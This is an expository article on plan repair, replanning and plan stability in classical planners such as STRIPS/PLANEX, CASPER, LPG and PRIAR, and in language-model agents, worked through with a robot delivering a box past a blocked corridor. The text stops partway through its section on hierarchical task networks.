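# Plan repair, replanning and plan stability in classical planners and language-model agents

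## What a plan is and what can be done when it breaks

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out in advance what a machine should do to reach a goal. A planner is a program that takes a description of the current situation, a goal and a list of available actions. It returns a plan, which is a set of actions, at least partly ordered, that should lead from that situation to the goal. Engineers have used planners in robots, spacecraft and web services. More recently, programs built on language models have begun to write plans, often in ordinary prose.

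A plan rests on predictions, and some of them turn out wrong. For example, someone may lock a door, a part may go missing, or a customer may want something else. The agent (the robot or program carrying out the plan) can then repair the steps that no longer work, make a new plan, or stop. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, trace work on this problem back to the beginnings of the field. STRIPS, a planner from 1971 whose notation researchers still use in modified form, had a companion program called Planex, which monitored the execution of a plan and revised it when necessary. The choice between repair and replanning affects how long the agent spends planning, as well as other people and machines that may have arranged their work around the old plan.

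### States, actions and causal links

A small example from the textbook by Ghallab and colleagues illustrates the basic terms. A robot and a container are both at location 1, and the goal is to have the container at location 2. A *state* lists the relevant facts at one moment, which in this example are where the robot is, where the container is, and whether the robot is carrying anything. A *goal* is a condition that some states satisfy and others don't. Each *action* has *preconditions*, which must be true before the agent can carry it out, and *effects*, which are the facts it makes true or false.

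| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Take the container at location 1 | Robot at 1, container at 1, robot empty | Container on robot, robot loaded |
| Move from 1 to 2 | Robot at 1 | Robot at 2, no longer at 1 |
| Put the container down at 2 | Robot at 2, container on robot | Container at 2, robot empty |

In symbols, γ(*s*, *a*) is the state that results from doing action *a* in state *s*. It has no value if a precondition of *a* is false in *s*. For a whole plan one applies the function repeatedly, feeding each action the state that the previous one produced:

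γ(*s*, ⟨*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ⟩) = γ(γ(*s*, *a*₁), ⟨*a*₂, …, *a*ₙ⟩)

A plan is valid from *s* if this calculation runs to the end and the final state satisfies the goal. For example, take, move, put is valid, but move, take, put isn't, because the robot has left the container behind by the second step.

A *causal link* records that one action supplies a condition that a later action needs. Taking the container supplies "container on robot" to the action of putting it down, and moving supplies "robot at 2" to the same action. Links also explain why the robot must take the container before moving. Taking it requires the robot to be at location 1, and moving destroys that condition. A *threat* is an action that could destroy a linked condition before the later action uses it. Planners remove threats by adding ordering constraints. If no link or threat requires an order between two actions, the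 plan can leave them unordered.

The links also show what needs repair when something goes wrong. If the container falls off during the move, the link from "take" to "put" fails but the link from "move" to "put" still holds, so another step must achieve the condition that "take" had achieved.

### How plans break

Classical planning, the branch that uses descriptions like the one above, assumes that only the agent's actions change the world, that every action has exactly its predicted outcome, and that the agent always knows the current state. It also does not model time explicitly. Ghallab and colleagues concede that few, if any, real environments satisfy all these assumptions. The assumptions make planning tractable, but something else must then handle surprises during execution.

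A *disruption* is a change in the world, the tools or the goal that leaves the plan invalid or worse than expected. *Plan Repair* (van der Krogt and de Weerdt, 2004) illustrates the main kinds with a trip to Edinburgh via Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. An action can fail, as when the traveller misses the train because of a long queue at the ticket counter. The state can differ from what the plan assumed, as when construction works mean that no trains run to Schiphol so early in the morning. The goal can also change, from being in Edinburgh to being at a particular place in Edinburgh. In that case the actions in the old plan may all still work without getting the traveller to the new destination.

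The "worse than expected" part of the definition covers plans that remain valid. If a faster route opens up, the old route still reaches the goal, so an agent that only checks whether its plan works will miss the faster one.

### What the agent can do

The response that takes the least work is to continue the plan, which is right when the disruption doesn't affect anything the remaining actions need. A slightly more sophisticated version, the textbook's Reactive-Execution procedure, also lets the agent skip steps. It checks whether the last action alone would reach the goal from the current state, then whether the last two would, and so on, and performs the first action of the shortest sequence that works. If somebody has already driven the loaded robot to location 2, the procedure skips the move and puts the container down.

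The agent can also retry, either by repeating the failed action or by finding another way to do the same step. This works for temporary faults, such as a grip that slipped once, but poorly for others. Ghallab and colleagues pose an exercise in which the container falls off every time the robot moves. An agent that makes the shortest new plan after each fall will go back for the container forever, even though each plan looks sound. Retrying therefore needs a limit or a record of what has failed. The book's Refinement Acting Engine, a program that carries out tasks by breaking them into steps according to stored methods, keeps a list of the methods that have already failed for a task and picks another that applies in the current state. If none is left, it treats the larger task as having failed and looks for another way to do that.

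*Plan repair* means producing a valid plan by changing parts of the existing one. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt describe it as alternating between removing actions that stand in the way and adding actions that solve the problem. Removal distinguishes repair from the ordinary planning they start from, which only adds constraints to a plan.

*Replanning from scratch* ignores the old plan. *Plan Commitment* (Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023) defines it as calling a planner with the new situation and taking whatever plan it returns. Other authors use the word more loosely. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt note that "replanning" is sometimes just another name for plan repair, so a paper's title doesn't reliably show which of the two the paper studies.

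Repair and replanning are different ways of arriving at a plan, but they can produce the same one. Suppose the robot has reached location 2, the container is back at location 1, and the only action left in the old plan is "put the container down at 2". A repair could keep that action and insert three before it: move back to 1, take the container, and move to 2. A planner starting from scratch would find the same four actions, since they are the shortest solution.

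Both methods depend on an accurate description of what has changed, so some diagnosis has to come first. In another variant of the exercise, the robot's wheels stop working just after it picks up the container. If the planner's list of actions still includes moving that robot, each new plan will begin with a move that can't happen. Once the description is correct, the problem has a solution, because a second robot at location 2 could put down its own load and fetch the container.

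Finally, the agent can stop. Run-Plan, the simplest executor in the textbook, stops whenever the next action's preconditions are false, reports failure, and lets its caller decide what to do next. If the caller is a person, the agent can add a question to the report, and the person may know things that aren't in any planner's description.

Ghallab and colleagues suggest that repairing the old plan can take less computing time than planning from scratch, and that it can improve *plan stability*, which is how close a revised plan stays to the one it replaces. They expect stability to matter when the agent has made commitments that would be hard to cancel, when it has obtained resources for use later in the plan, and when radical changes in response to a trivial problem might confuse users. These reasons are plausible, but the textbook doesn't test them.

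### Where a language-model agent keeps its plan

A language model is a large neural network trained to predict likely continuations of a text. A *language-model agent* is a program in which such a model repeatedly chooses actions, such as calls to software tools, and reads the results before choosing again. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) describes an agent that operates a robot. The model can request a snapshot of current sensor readings and call robot skills such as navigation and manipulation. Each call returns an outcome, such as success, failure or a short error trace. The software has no fixed rule for when to replan, so the plan changes when the model reads a bad result and chooses a different action. According to the paper, the model may make up a plausible but incorrect cause for a failure if it lacks explicit feedback. This is a serious problem when different failures, such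 as a dropped container and a broken wheel, need different responses.

In a classical system, the plan is a data structure that anyone can inspect. A language-model agent may have something similar. In *Plan-and-Patch* (2026), the model writes a complete hierarchical plan before it acts, and every lowest-level step contains an action, its arguments and the expected observation. The expected observation works much like an effect in a classical description, since a mismatch shows the step at which the world diverged from the plan.

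Many agents have a less definite plan. The model may write early on that it will try the lift and then look for the bench, and this sentence stays in its context (the text that the model reads before each choice) as tool results accumulate. Nothing forces later actions to follow the sentence, and if they depart from it, nothing records when the plan changed. Other agents write down no plan and choose each action from the goal and the latest result. The network may well represent something about later steps internally, but not in a form that an ordinary checking program could read. It's hard to say what "repairing the plan" would mean for such an agent, because there is no old plan to compare with the new one.

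The form a plan is written in also affects what can be done when it breaks. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) divides robot plans into those written in natural language, those written as programs or constraints, and those made of skills or policies (learned rules for choosing actions in each situation). Natural-language plans are easy to revise as observations change. Translation into a formal planning language allows automatic checking, but the checks are reliable only to the extent that both the translation and the formal description match the physical environment.

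*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compares agents that plan in prose with agents that plan in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems. After replanning, the share of plan steps that matched human plans fell from 79.6% to 65.0% for prose and stayed at 84.6% for PDDL. The agents still completed considerably more of their subgoals with the revised plans, which they had made after exploring the websites, so a plan can work better even when it matches human plans less closely.

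### The robot and the blocked corridor

A slightly richer delivery problem brings out what is at stake in the choice. A robot has picked up a box from a shelf, and it has five actions left:

1. Go from the shelf to corridor A.
2. Go from corridor A to the lift.
3. Ride the lift.
4. Go from the lift to bench 5.
5. Hand over the box at bench 5.

The goal is to get the box to a technician, who has been told to expect it at bench 5 by 10:00. Corridor A is now blocked.

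The first two actions are impossible, and with them goes the supplier of one condition that the third action needs, namely that the robot is at the lift. Everything from the lift onwards would still work if the robot could get there. The robot could wait and try the corridor again, or it could ask someone. If it is going to change its plan, it has three candidates:

| Plan | Actions | Handover | Arrival |
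|---|---|---|---|
| B | Shelf to corridor B, corridor B to lift, ride lift, lift to bench 5, hand over | Bench 5 | 10:10 |
| C | Ramp to bench 2, hand over | Bench 2 | 9:50 |
| D | Ramp to bench 5, hand over | Bench 5 | 9:55 |

All three plans achieve the goal as stated, assuming the technician can learn of a new place or wait longer. Plan B rejoins the original route at the lift and follows it from there. Plan C delivers earliest. Plan D avoids the lift and ends at the original bench.

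A planner that had only the formal goal couldn't choose between these options, because "the technician has the box" doesn't specify a bench or a time. Someone has to decide what else should count: keeping *plan distance* small (in its simplest form, the number of actions found in only one of the two plans), arriving early, or matching what the technician has heard. It may also matter whether a supervisor was expecting to see the robot come out of the lift.

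### Two things called commitment

Writers on planning use "commitment" in at least two senses. One is an agent's persistence with its own plan. Once the robot has decided to take the lift, it sticks to that decision unless it has a good reason to reconsider. The other is a *commitment to others*, something that another agent or person has been led to rely on, such as a place, a time or a booked resource. For example, the technician is relying on a box arriving at bench 5 by 10:00.

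Persistence concerns the agent's own actions, while a promise concerns what someone else will find when the agent is done, so an agent can do either without the other. Under plan B, the robot sticks to most of its original plan but arrives ten minutes later than the technician expected. Under plan D, it abandons the whole route, but the technician would notice nothing unusual. The agent also can't withdraw a promise just by changing its mind.

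The literature doesn't always separate these two meanings, and sometimes it adds a third. Babli and colleagues are motivated by the promise sense, citing agents that have "made bookings and commitments to others", but they measure how much a repaired plan reuses the objects and resources of the original. That measure is a reasonable substitute when others have planned around those resources. It works less well when the promise is about a time, because a robot can use the same lift and bench and still be late. The robot's five actions also don't record what anyone told the technician, so a planner could keep that promise only by luck unless somebody writes it down as a separate requirement.

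## Checking and extending a plan while it is carried out

*Execution monitoring* means checking, while the agent acts, whether the rest of the plan still works. An agent that checks only its next action finds problems late. If the lift in the delivery example breaks down while the robot is still at the shelf, an executor like Run-Plan will send the robot all the way to the lift before stopping. A monitor can catch the problem earlier by simulating the remaining actions from the current state. PLANEX, the monitor that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built for their robot Shakey, instead lists in advance the conditions each remaining stretch of the plan needs, then compares those lists with the robot's current model of the world.

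Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, point out that many execution problems would disappear if the system replanned from scratch after every action. They rejected this as too slow. Their planner, STRIPS, took about two minutes to find a four-action plan and more than twelve minutes to find a seven-action plan.

### What each stretch of the plan needs

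PLANEX calculates a *kernel* for each action in the plan. This is the set of facts that must be true for the agent to start at that action and still reach the goal. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, computes the kernels backwards. For a plan of *n* actions, the last kernel is just the goal:

*K*ₙ₊₁ = goal

*K*ᵢ = preconditions of action *i*, plus everything in *K*ᵢ₊₁ that action *i* does not itself make true

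Planning researchers call this kind of backward calculation *regression*. Fritz (2005), in *Execution Monitoring*, observes that it needs no extra computation in STRIPS, which already reasons backwards from the goal when it makes the plan. The calculation is simple because the language for describing actions is simple. For instance, STRIPS has no actions whose effects vary with the circumstances.

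Many facts belong to several kernels, so PLANEX stores all the kernels in one *triangle table*. Here is one for the delivery robot, with simplified preconditions. Each row lists the facts an action needs, and each column shows where those facts come from.

| Needed for | True beforehand | Added by 1 | Added by 2 | Added by 3 | Added by 4 | Added by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shelf to corridor A | Robot at shelf, corridor A clear | | | | | |
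| 2. Corridor A to lift | Corridor A clear | Robot in corridor A | | | | |
| 3. Ride lift | Lift working | | Robot at lift, lower floor | | | |
| 4. Lift to bench 5 | | | | Robot at lift, upper floor | | |
| 5. Hand over | Robot holding box | | | | Robot at bench 5 | |
| Goal | | | | | | Technician has box |

The kernel for an action consists of the entries in its row and all the rows below, in the columns to the left of the one that the action fills. For action 3, these are "lift working", "robot holding box" and "robot at lift, lower floor". Corridor A isn't in the list because the rest of the plan doesn't use the corridor once the robot has reached the lift.

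### Resuming at the latest possible point

After every action, PLANEX tests the kernels in reverse order, starting with the goal. If the goal is true, it stops. Otherwise it finds the latest true kernel and performs the corresponding action. If no kernel is true, it calls STRIPS. The textbook's Reactive-Execution procedure follows the same rule by simulation. With the table, a single test can rule out several kernels at once. For example, if the robot has dropped the box, kernels 1 to 5 all fail. This saved a lot of time in 1971, when each test required running a theorem prover.

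In the delivery example, this rule produces quite different behaviour depending on what goes wrong:

- The robot sets off for the lift but stalls in corridor A. Kernel 2 is still the latest true one, so the robot repeats action 2.
- Somebody wheels the robot, box and all, to the lift door on the upper floor. Kernel 4 is true, so the robot skips the ride and drives to bench 5.
- The lift breaks down while the robot is at the shelf. Kernels 1 to 3 all contain "lift working" and the later ones need the robot to be somewhere else, so PLANEX calls the planner before the robot has moved.

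The blocked corridor also leaves no kernel true. In the 1971 version, PLANEX then gives STRIPS each kernel as a separate goal, so that the robot can take a short detour and rejoin the old plan. In plan D from the earlier table, the robot makes kernel 5 true with one new action, going up the ramp to bench 5. In plan B, it makes kernel 3 true with two new actions, going through corridor B to the lift. In plan C, it reaches the goal directly by taking the ramp to bench 2 and handing over the box there. Fikes gives no rule for choosing among the kernels, so the new route depends on which solution STRIPS finds.

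The 1972 version might not need to call the planner. It replaces many of the specific names in a plan with parameters, so "corridor A" could become "any clear corridor that joins the shelf to the lift". Kernel 1 would then be true with corridor B as the parameter's value, and the robot would follow plan B. Fikes and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robot finds the door between the second and third rooms of its route locked and goes around through a fourth.

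The longest worked example is a scenario Fikes wrote to show how the system should behave, not a log of a real run. The robot has to push three boxes together, and its map is wrong in three places. It bumps into a box missing from the map and retries the move by another route. It finds that two of the boxes are already touching, so it skips the push that would join them. Then it reaches a closed door that the map showed as open. STRIPS supplies a five-action detour through two other doors, and the robot returns to the old plan for the final push. The experiments in the 1972 paper measured planning time with and without stored plans, but not how often the monitor rescued a failing plan.

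Fritz identifies a case that PLANEX can't handle. If an action never has the effect listed in its description, the action's kernel stays true and the robot repeats the action forever, much as with the container that falls off at every move. PLANEX also can't detect that the robot is running late, because 10:00 doesn't appear in the triangle table.

### Planning that continues during execution

PLANEX starts with a complete plan and returns to the planner only when that plan fails. In *continual planning*, the agent keeps planning as it acts. *A Survey of Research in Distributed, Continual Planning* (desJardins, Durfee and colleagues, 1999) describes an approach that alternates between planning and execution. The agent considers uncertainty about present and future states, and it can replan when the situation changes or an action fails. The survey addresses problems large enough to need several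 programs and human planners working together.

Spacecraft are well suited to this because they are far from help. The traditional method is to plan in batches. The planner on NASA's Deep Space One probe took about four hours to produce a three-day plan. If something goes wrong partway through a batch, the spacecraft must operate without a valid plan until the next one is ready. *Using Iterative Repair to Improve the Responsiveness of Planning and Scheduling* (Chien, Knight and colleagues, 2000) presents CASPER, a system meant to shorten this gap.

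CASPER always has a plan for a fixed period ahead, and the period moves forward with the clock. It also keeps a projection, which is a prediction of how the spacecraft's state and resources will change if the plan is carried out. When a sensor reading or a new goal arrives, CASPER updates the projection and looks for conflicts. For example, if science data compress less well than expected, the projection may show the memory overflowing later in the day. CASPER's repair method comes from the ASPEN planner. Rabideau, Knight and colleagues call it *iterative repair* in *Iterative Repair Planning for Spacecraft Operations Using the ASPEN System*. The program classifies each violated constraint as a type of conflict and tries to fix it, for instance by moving an activity.

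The planner therefore revises the plan only when it predicts a conflict, and most updates don't cause one. In simulations by Chien and colleagues, the plan received about 18,000 updates per run, mostly battery readings, and only 86 caused conflicts that the planner had to deal with. CASPER starts each repair from the existing plan. It also locks any activity due to start within the next few seconds, to avoid changing a command that the spacecraft is already carrying out. It plans distant activities only in outline, because detailed plans for the far future would probably need redoing.

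Chien and colleagues used simulations to compare CASPER with a planner that made one plan and ignored all feedback, and with a system that stopped when an activity failed and planned again from scratch. The simulations covered about 80 hours of work by a lander on a comet. The lander had to drill three holes, heat samples in two ovens and send back the results. Drilling times, power use and transmission rates varied at random, and each oven had a 50% chance of failing.

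| Method | Average time to a correct plan | Average invalid commands |
|---|---|---|
| CASPER | 1.1 seconds | 2.4 |
| Replanning from scratch after a failure | 20.1 seconds | 18.0 |
| One plan, no feedback | Never replans | 54.8 |

CASPER still issued some invalid commands because the lander kept following the old plan during each repair. Faster repairs leave less time for this to happen.

The counts of completed science goals are less reliable. CASPER averaged 20.1 out of 24. For replanning from scratch, the paper gives an overall average of 6.7, but it also gives 16.9 and 10.6 for the two halves of the experiment, which would average 13.7. It also reports 24.7 completed goals for CASPER in one half, which is more than the 24 available. CASPER probably did achieve more, but it's hard to say by how much. The two systems also differ in two ways. CASPER repairs the old plan and reacts to problems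 it predicts, while the other system replans from scratch and only after something fails, so some of CASPER's advantage may come from the earlier warning.

Chien and colleagues name two weaknesses of this early version of CASPER. It could respond only between activities, because it had no model of the state that would result from interrupting one halfway. It might therefore have to wait for a half-hour drilling operation to end before responding to a problem. The team had also tested only conflicts as a trigger for changing the plan, so if drilling finished early, nothing prompted the planner to fit in another sample.

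### CASPER in orbit

The comet mission was only a concept, but CASPER ran on a NASA satellite, Earth Observing One, from January 2004. It was part of a package that also included image analysis and a separate program for executing plans. NASA's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* describes a typical use. The satellite photographs Mount Etna, and the onboard software looks for fresh lava. If it finds some, the satellite sends the image to the ground. If not, the software gives CASPER the next target on the list as a new goal, and CASPER changes the plan to make room for it. Here CASPER usually revises the plan because the goals have changed, even though nothing has gone wrong.

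Engineers declared the package validated in May 2004, after running each of four kinds of test five times. In November it became the satellite's main operations system, and by August 2005 it had acquired more than 3,000 further sets of data. NASA credits it with saving about $1 million a year in operating costs. The satellite used it until 2017. NASA's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb* reports totals of more than 67,000 images and about 3 million commands, and says that the planning system, including ASPEN on the ground, controlled everything except orbital manoeuvres.

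Planning was far slower in orbit than in the simulations. The satellite's processor ran at about 8 million instructions per second, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 million for an ordinary desktop computer of the time, and planning took tens of minutes. According to Tech Briefs, the package needed about an hour to analyse an image and respond to it. That is fast enough for tracking a lava flow but too slow for a robot moving along a corridor. The flight figures are good evidence that a satellite can run for years on a plan that software keeps revising. They provide little evidence about repair in particular, because they cover the whole package and NASA had no second satellite replanning from scratch for comparison.

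### Leaving part of the plan until later

CASPER's projection needs an estimate of everything that affects the plan, but sometimes an agent has no sensible estimate, as when a robot must cross a building without knowing which doors are open. The robot could plan a branch for every possibility, but in the worst case the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of doors. Brenner and Nebel (2009), in *Continual planning and acting in dynamic multiagent environments*, instead let the agent leave a gap in the plan, provided that the plan also includes finding out what the agent needs to know to fill it.

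They do this with a placeholder called an *assertion*. It has preconditions and effects, so an ordinary planner can use it like any other action, but the agent can never execute it. At least one precondition is a *replanning condition*, which typically requires the agent to know some fact. The delivery robot might have a placeholder "get from the shelf to the lift", with the replanning condition "robot knows whether corridor A is clear". Its first plan would be to drive to where it can see the corridor, look, use the placeholder to get to the lift, and carry on as before. Once it has looked, the replanning condition is true. By definition this makes the plan invalid, so the planner has to replace the placeholder with real moves, through corridor A or by another route.

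The same technique can also help when an agent doesn't yet know how to do part of a task. Brenner and Nebel describe a household robot that plans to identify the dishwasher's brand, download the manual, and only then work out how to operate the machine.

The agent revises its plan when it can fill a placeholder or when the remaining actions would no longer reach the goal from the current state. It keeps the actions it can still execute, drops those that depend on conditions it can no longer achieve, and plans onwards from the end of what remains. Brenner and Nebel acknowledge that simple replanning would also work if stability didn't matter. They keep the usable part of the plan because, in a team, a change to one agent's plan can force others to revise theirs. The agent also predicts what it should perceive after each action, and crosses the action off only if what it perceives matches the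 prediction.

All of this relies on the agent's beliefs about the world, which may be out of date. Brenner and Nebel tested how much this matters in a simulation where several agents crossed a grid and got in each other's way. They varied how far each agent could see and how long it remembered what it had seen. The figures are success rates on a 10 × 10 grid:

| Sensing range | No memory | Memory of five cycles | Permanent memory |
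|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 37% | 62% | 54% |
| 2 cells | 84% | 88% | 83% |
| 5 cells | 96% | 99% | 90% |

Agents that forgot after five cycles did best at every range. An agent with a permanent memory still treats a cell as blocked after the obstacle has moved away, so it never checks the cell again. The percentages somewhat overstate how well the agents did, because the test used only problems that agents with a full view of the grid had solved.

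Agents with a full view replanned almost as often as those with a limited view, and often spent more than twice as long planning. They had worked out their whole route in detail, so another agent stepping onto any part of it could spoil the plan. This gives some support to CASPER's practice of planning the distant future only in outline.

An agent that postpones a decision may later find that it has no good option left. A designer who uses a placeholder assumes that the agent will find a way to fill it in later, and the designer can be wrong. Brenner and Nebel acknowledge that their agents can end up in dead ends, including physical ones. If the robot drives down a one-way passage to look at a corridor and finds it blocked, a complete plan made in advance might have been better, provided the robot could have made one.

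### What a program needs in order to check a plan

PLANEX, CASPER and the agents in the grid all need someone to write down what each action requires and what it should achieve, in a form that a program can test. These descriptions are never complete, because nobody can list every condition that an action needs to work. Fritz traces this difficulty to John McCarthy, who named it the *qualification problem* in 1977. For example, if no one listed "floor not wet" as a condition, the robot could slide into the wall even when every kernel is true.

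A monitor needs to check expected effects as well as preconditions. Checking preconditions gives early warning, as when a broken lift is detected while the robot is still at the shelf. Checking effects catches failures that no precondition anticipated, but only after they have happened. If the robot isn't at the lift after a move there, the monitor can detect that the move failed without identifying the cause. Neither check helps if the information the monitor receives is wrong, as when a software tool returns a bad answer without an error message.

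Suppose the plan is instead the sentence "Take the box through corridor A to the lift, then hand it over at bench 5." One advantage of prose is that a person or a language model can see that a blocked corridor matters, and may even think of the wet floor, which no designer listed. But a program can't calculate a kernel from the sentence, so it can't tell whether a broken lift has already ruined the plan or where the robot could rejoin it. Expected observations like those in *Plan-and-Patch* solve only part of the problem, because the program can't work out which later steps are now impossible without also knowing what those steps require.

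Skipped steps are also harder to interpret when a plan is written in prose. PLANEX skips an action only when a later kernel is true, which anyone can check, but the text of a language model's plan doesn't show whether a skipped step had become unnecessary or was left out by mistake.

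## How planners repair a broken plan

PLANEX could skip steps or find a way back to a later point in the old plan, but it couldn't change anything after that point. A more general repair algorithm has to decide which old actions to drop and what to replace them with. How well it does this depends largely on the information it has about the plan. Some algorithms have little more than the list of actions, while others also have a record of why each action is there or which larger task it belongs to.

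### Removing actions, then planning forward

Suppose someone plans to drive to a meeting and finds that the car has a flat tyre. One repair is to add the actions for changing the tyre and leave the rest of the plan alone. If that would make the driver late, it's better to remove the drive and add a taxi ride. A planner that only adds actions could come up with the tyre change but not the taxi. *Plan Repair as an Extension of Planning* (2005), by van der Krogt and de Weerdt, offers a template that allows both:

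1. If nothing could turn the current partial plan into a solution, give up on it.
2. If the partial plan already solves the problem, return it.
3. Otherwise, either remove something or add something, and note the result in a history so as not to try the same partial plan twice.
4. Pick one of the resulting partial plans and start again.

This leaves open which actions to remove. Even a five-action plan has 31 possible sets of actions to remove, and the number roughly doubles with each further action. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt therefore work inwards from the two ends of the plan. A *removal tree* can start from an action that depends on the initial state and grow by adding the actions that use its effects. It can also start from an action that achieves a goal, or has an effect that nothing uses, and grow by adding the actions that supply its conditions. The program considers all trees of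 depth 1, then depth 2, and so on, and merges any trees of the same depth that share an action. For each set of actions it could remove, it uses the planner's heuristic (a quick estimate of the remaining work) to judge how hard the plan would be to complete, then tries the easiest one.

In the delivery example, the robot is at the shelf, corridor A is blocked, and the plan has five actions: two moves to the lift, the ride, the move to bench 5, and the handover. For simplicity, the table shows only the causal links that involve the robot's position.

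| Depth | Actions to remove | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1} or {5} | At least one move through corridor A remains, so the plan can't work |
| 2 | {1, 2} or {4, 5} | Removing 1 and 2 leaves a usable ending, and two moves through corridor B lead to it |
| 3 | {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} share an action, so they merge into {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | The planner starts from scratch |

The program stops at depth 2 with plan B. To estimate the work there, it treats actions 3 to 5 as a single action that needs a working lift, the box on board, and the robot at the lift. These three facts are also PLANEX's kernel for action 3.

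If corridor B were blocked as well, the program would continue to depth 3 and discard everything. A planner starting from scratch would probably find plan C, which is the shortest but goes to bench 2. Plan D keeps the handover at bench 5, but the program can't reach it by repair because it never tries removing exactly actions 1 to 4.

How the designer describes the actions also affects how much of the plan the program keeps. Suppose every action requires a charged battery, and the battery is charged at the start. Every action is then the root of a removal tree, and the trees of depth 2 overlap along the whole plan, so the program replans from scratch even though corridor B is open.

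GPG, an older system by Alfonso Gerevini and Ivan Serina, instead keeps the opening actions that still work and the closing actions that would still reach the goal, and plans new actions to connect them. If it can't connect them, it drops more of the original actions and tries again. With both corridors blocked, if GPG drops one action at a time, it would eventually keep only the handover at bench 5 and find the ramp, which gives plan D.

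Van der Krogt and de Weerdt built their method into an existing planner, VHPOP, by adding about 2,700 lines of code to its 21,000. On more than 250 benchmark problems, repair was faster than planning from scratch in all but a few cases. On some problems, VHPOP's heuristic led it in the wrong direction while it was completing what remained of the old plan. In one logistics problem, the planner backtracked 228 times when repairing the plan, compared with 45 times when planning from scratch.

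The repaired plans were also slightly longer. For example, suppose a robot was going to carry a ball from room A to room B, and the goal changes to room C. The program can keep the old delivery and add three actions that take the ball from B to C, or remove the old delivery and add four actions. It picks the option that adds fewer actions, so the ball goes to C by way of B.

### Fixing one flaw at a time

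LPG, a later planner by Gerevini and Serina, uses local search. It starts with a plan that may contain flaws and changes it a little at a time until none are left. A flaw is a condition that some action needs and nothing supplies. LPG can fix a flaw by adding an action that supplies the condition or by removing the action that needs it. To repair a plan, LPG starts the search from the old plan instead of an empty one.

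With corridor A blocked, a run might go like this:

1. Action 1 needs corridor A to be clear, and the robot has no action that would clear it. LPG removes action 1.
2. Action 2 now lacks two conditions, a clear corridor and a robot in it. LPG removes action 2.
3. Action 3, the ride, needs the robot to be at the lift. LPG adds a move from corridor B to the lift.
4. The new move needs the robot to be in corridor B. LPG adds a move there from the shelf, and no flaws remain.

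This is plan B again, but at step 3 LPG could have removed the ride instead and ended up with one of the plans that use the ramp. It chooses by scoring each possible change, mainly on how much further work the change is likely to cause. It occasionally chooses at random, because always taking the best-scoring change can make the search loop. When Maria Fox, Gerevini and colleagues adapted LPG for repair in 2006, they added a penalty for departing from the old plan, so that changes that keep more of it score better.

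LPG doesn't need a record of why each action was put in the plan, since it can recalculate what is missing after each change. But its local search doesn't try every possibility, so a repair may exist even when LPG fails to find one.

### Recording the reason for each step

Kambhampati and Hendler (1992), in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, take the opposite approach and save the planner's reasons along with the plan. Their system, PRIAR, stores each reason as a *validation*, which has four parts:

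(*E*, *n*ₛ, *C*, *n*_d)

This means that effect *E* of step *n*ₛ satisfies condition *C* of step *n*_d. This causal link lists the effect and the condition separately because they can differ. For instance, the effect "the quantity equals 10" can satisfy the condition "the quantity is greater than 7". If the quantity drops to 8, PRIAR can replace the supporting fact and leave the plan unchanged.

When the state or the goals change, PRIAR looks for validations that no longer hold and applies a different repair to each type of problem:

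| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| Nothing needs a condition any more | Remove the steps that served only that condition, then check whatever supported those steps |
| A new goal has no support | Add the task of achieving it |
| A supporting fact has become false, but the planner can restore it | Add the task of restoring it |
| A supporting fact has become false, and the planner can't restore it | Undo the choice that relied on it and choose another way to do that task |
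| The new state already supplies something that steps were going to achieve | Remove those steps, if this causes no new conflicts |

The resulting plan still has some tasks to fill in, so PRIAR passes it to an ordinary planner. Where the planner has several ways to do a task, PRIAR favours the one that should disturb the fewest remaining validations.

In the delivery example, the repair depends on how the designer classified "corridor A clear". If it's a condition the robot can achieve, perhaps by asking a porter to move some crates, PRIAR adds that task and keeps the route. If it's a *filter condition*, one the planner must not try to achieve, PRIAR drops corridor A and looks for another way to the lift.

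Kambhampati (1990), in *A Theory of Plan Modification*, gives an example with toy blocks that is easy to follow by hand. The old plan starts with three blocks, J, K and L, side by side on a table. It puts K on J and then L on K. In the new problem, J is sitting on top of L, and the finished stack must stand on a fourth block, I. PRIAR finds two problems:

- The old plan relied on L having nothing on top of it, which is no longer true. PRIAR adds the task of clearing L.
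- The goal "J on I" is new and has no support. PRIAR adds the task of achieving it.

To clear L, the planner could put J on the table, on K or on I. Putting J on I also achieves the new goal, so the repaired plan needs only one new action, followed by the two old actions unchanged.

PRIAR removes parts of a plan conservatively, which can be a mistake. Kambhampati and Hendler imagine a plan in which someone goes to the airport to catch a flight and buys a newspaper there. If the flight is no longer needed but the newspaper is, PRIAR keeps the trip to the airport, because part of it still serves a goal.

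In about 80 sets of trials with block-stacking problems, adapting an existing plan with PRIAR took 79% less computing time on average than planning from scratch. A twelve-block problem took 1,759 seconds from scratch and between 21 and 77 seconds with PRIAR, depending on which old plan it started from. In these trials PRIAR adapted stored plans to new problems, and no plan failed partway through execution. When a plan does fail partway, Kambhampati and Hendler apply the same procedure to the entire original plan, including the steps already carried out. This is useful if something has undone finished work, since the old steps for doing it may work again. They say this approach suits one-off accidents better than repeated ones, such as a greasy block that keeps slipping out of the gripper.

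Recorded reasons show which decisions a change affects, but not which of them to reverse. Doyle and Wellman (1990), in *Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities*, criticise existing reason-tracking programs for making this choice without information about which outcome was preferable. A small change could also cause such a program to recheck the whole plan. Doyle and Wellman propose revising part of a plan only when the expected benefit outweighs the effort of working out the revision. That would sometimes mean knowingly leaving an inconsistency in place.

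### Repairing a hierarchy of tasks

PRIAR's planner builds plans by breaking large tasks into smaller ones until only executable actions remain. Researchers call this *hierarchical task network* (HTN) planning. The designer supplies *methods*, each of which gives one way to break down a task and may have its own preconditions. The finished plan is a tree with the actions at the ends of its branches. The delivery plan might look like this:

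- Deliver the box (method: at bench 5)
  - Get to bench 5 (method: by lift)
    - Get to the lift (method: by corridor A)
      - 1. Shelf to corridor A
      - 2. Corridor A to lift
    - 3. Ride lift
    - 4. Lift to bench 5
  - 5. Hand over at bench 5

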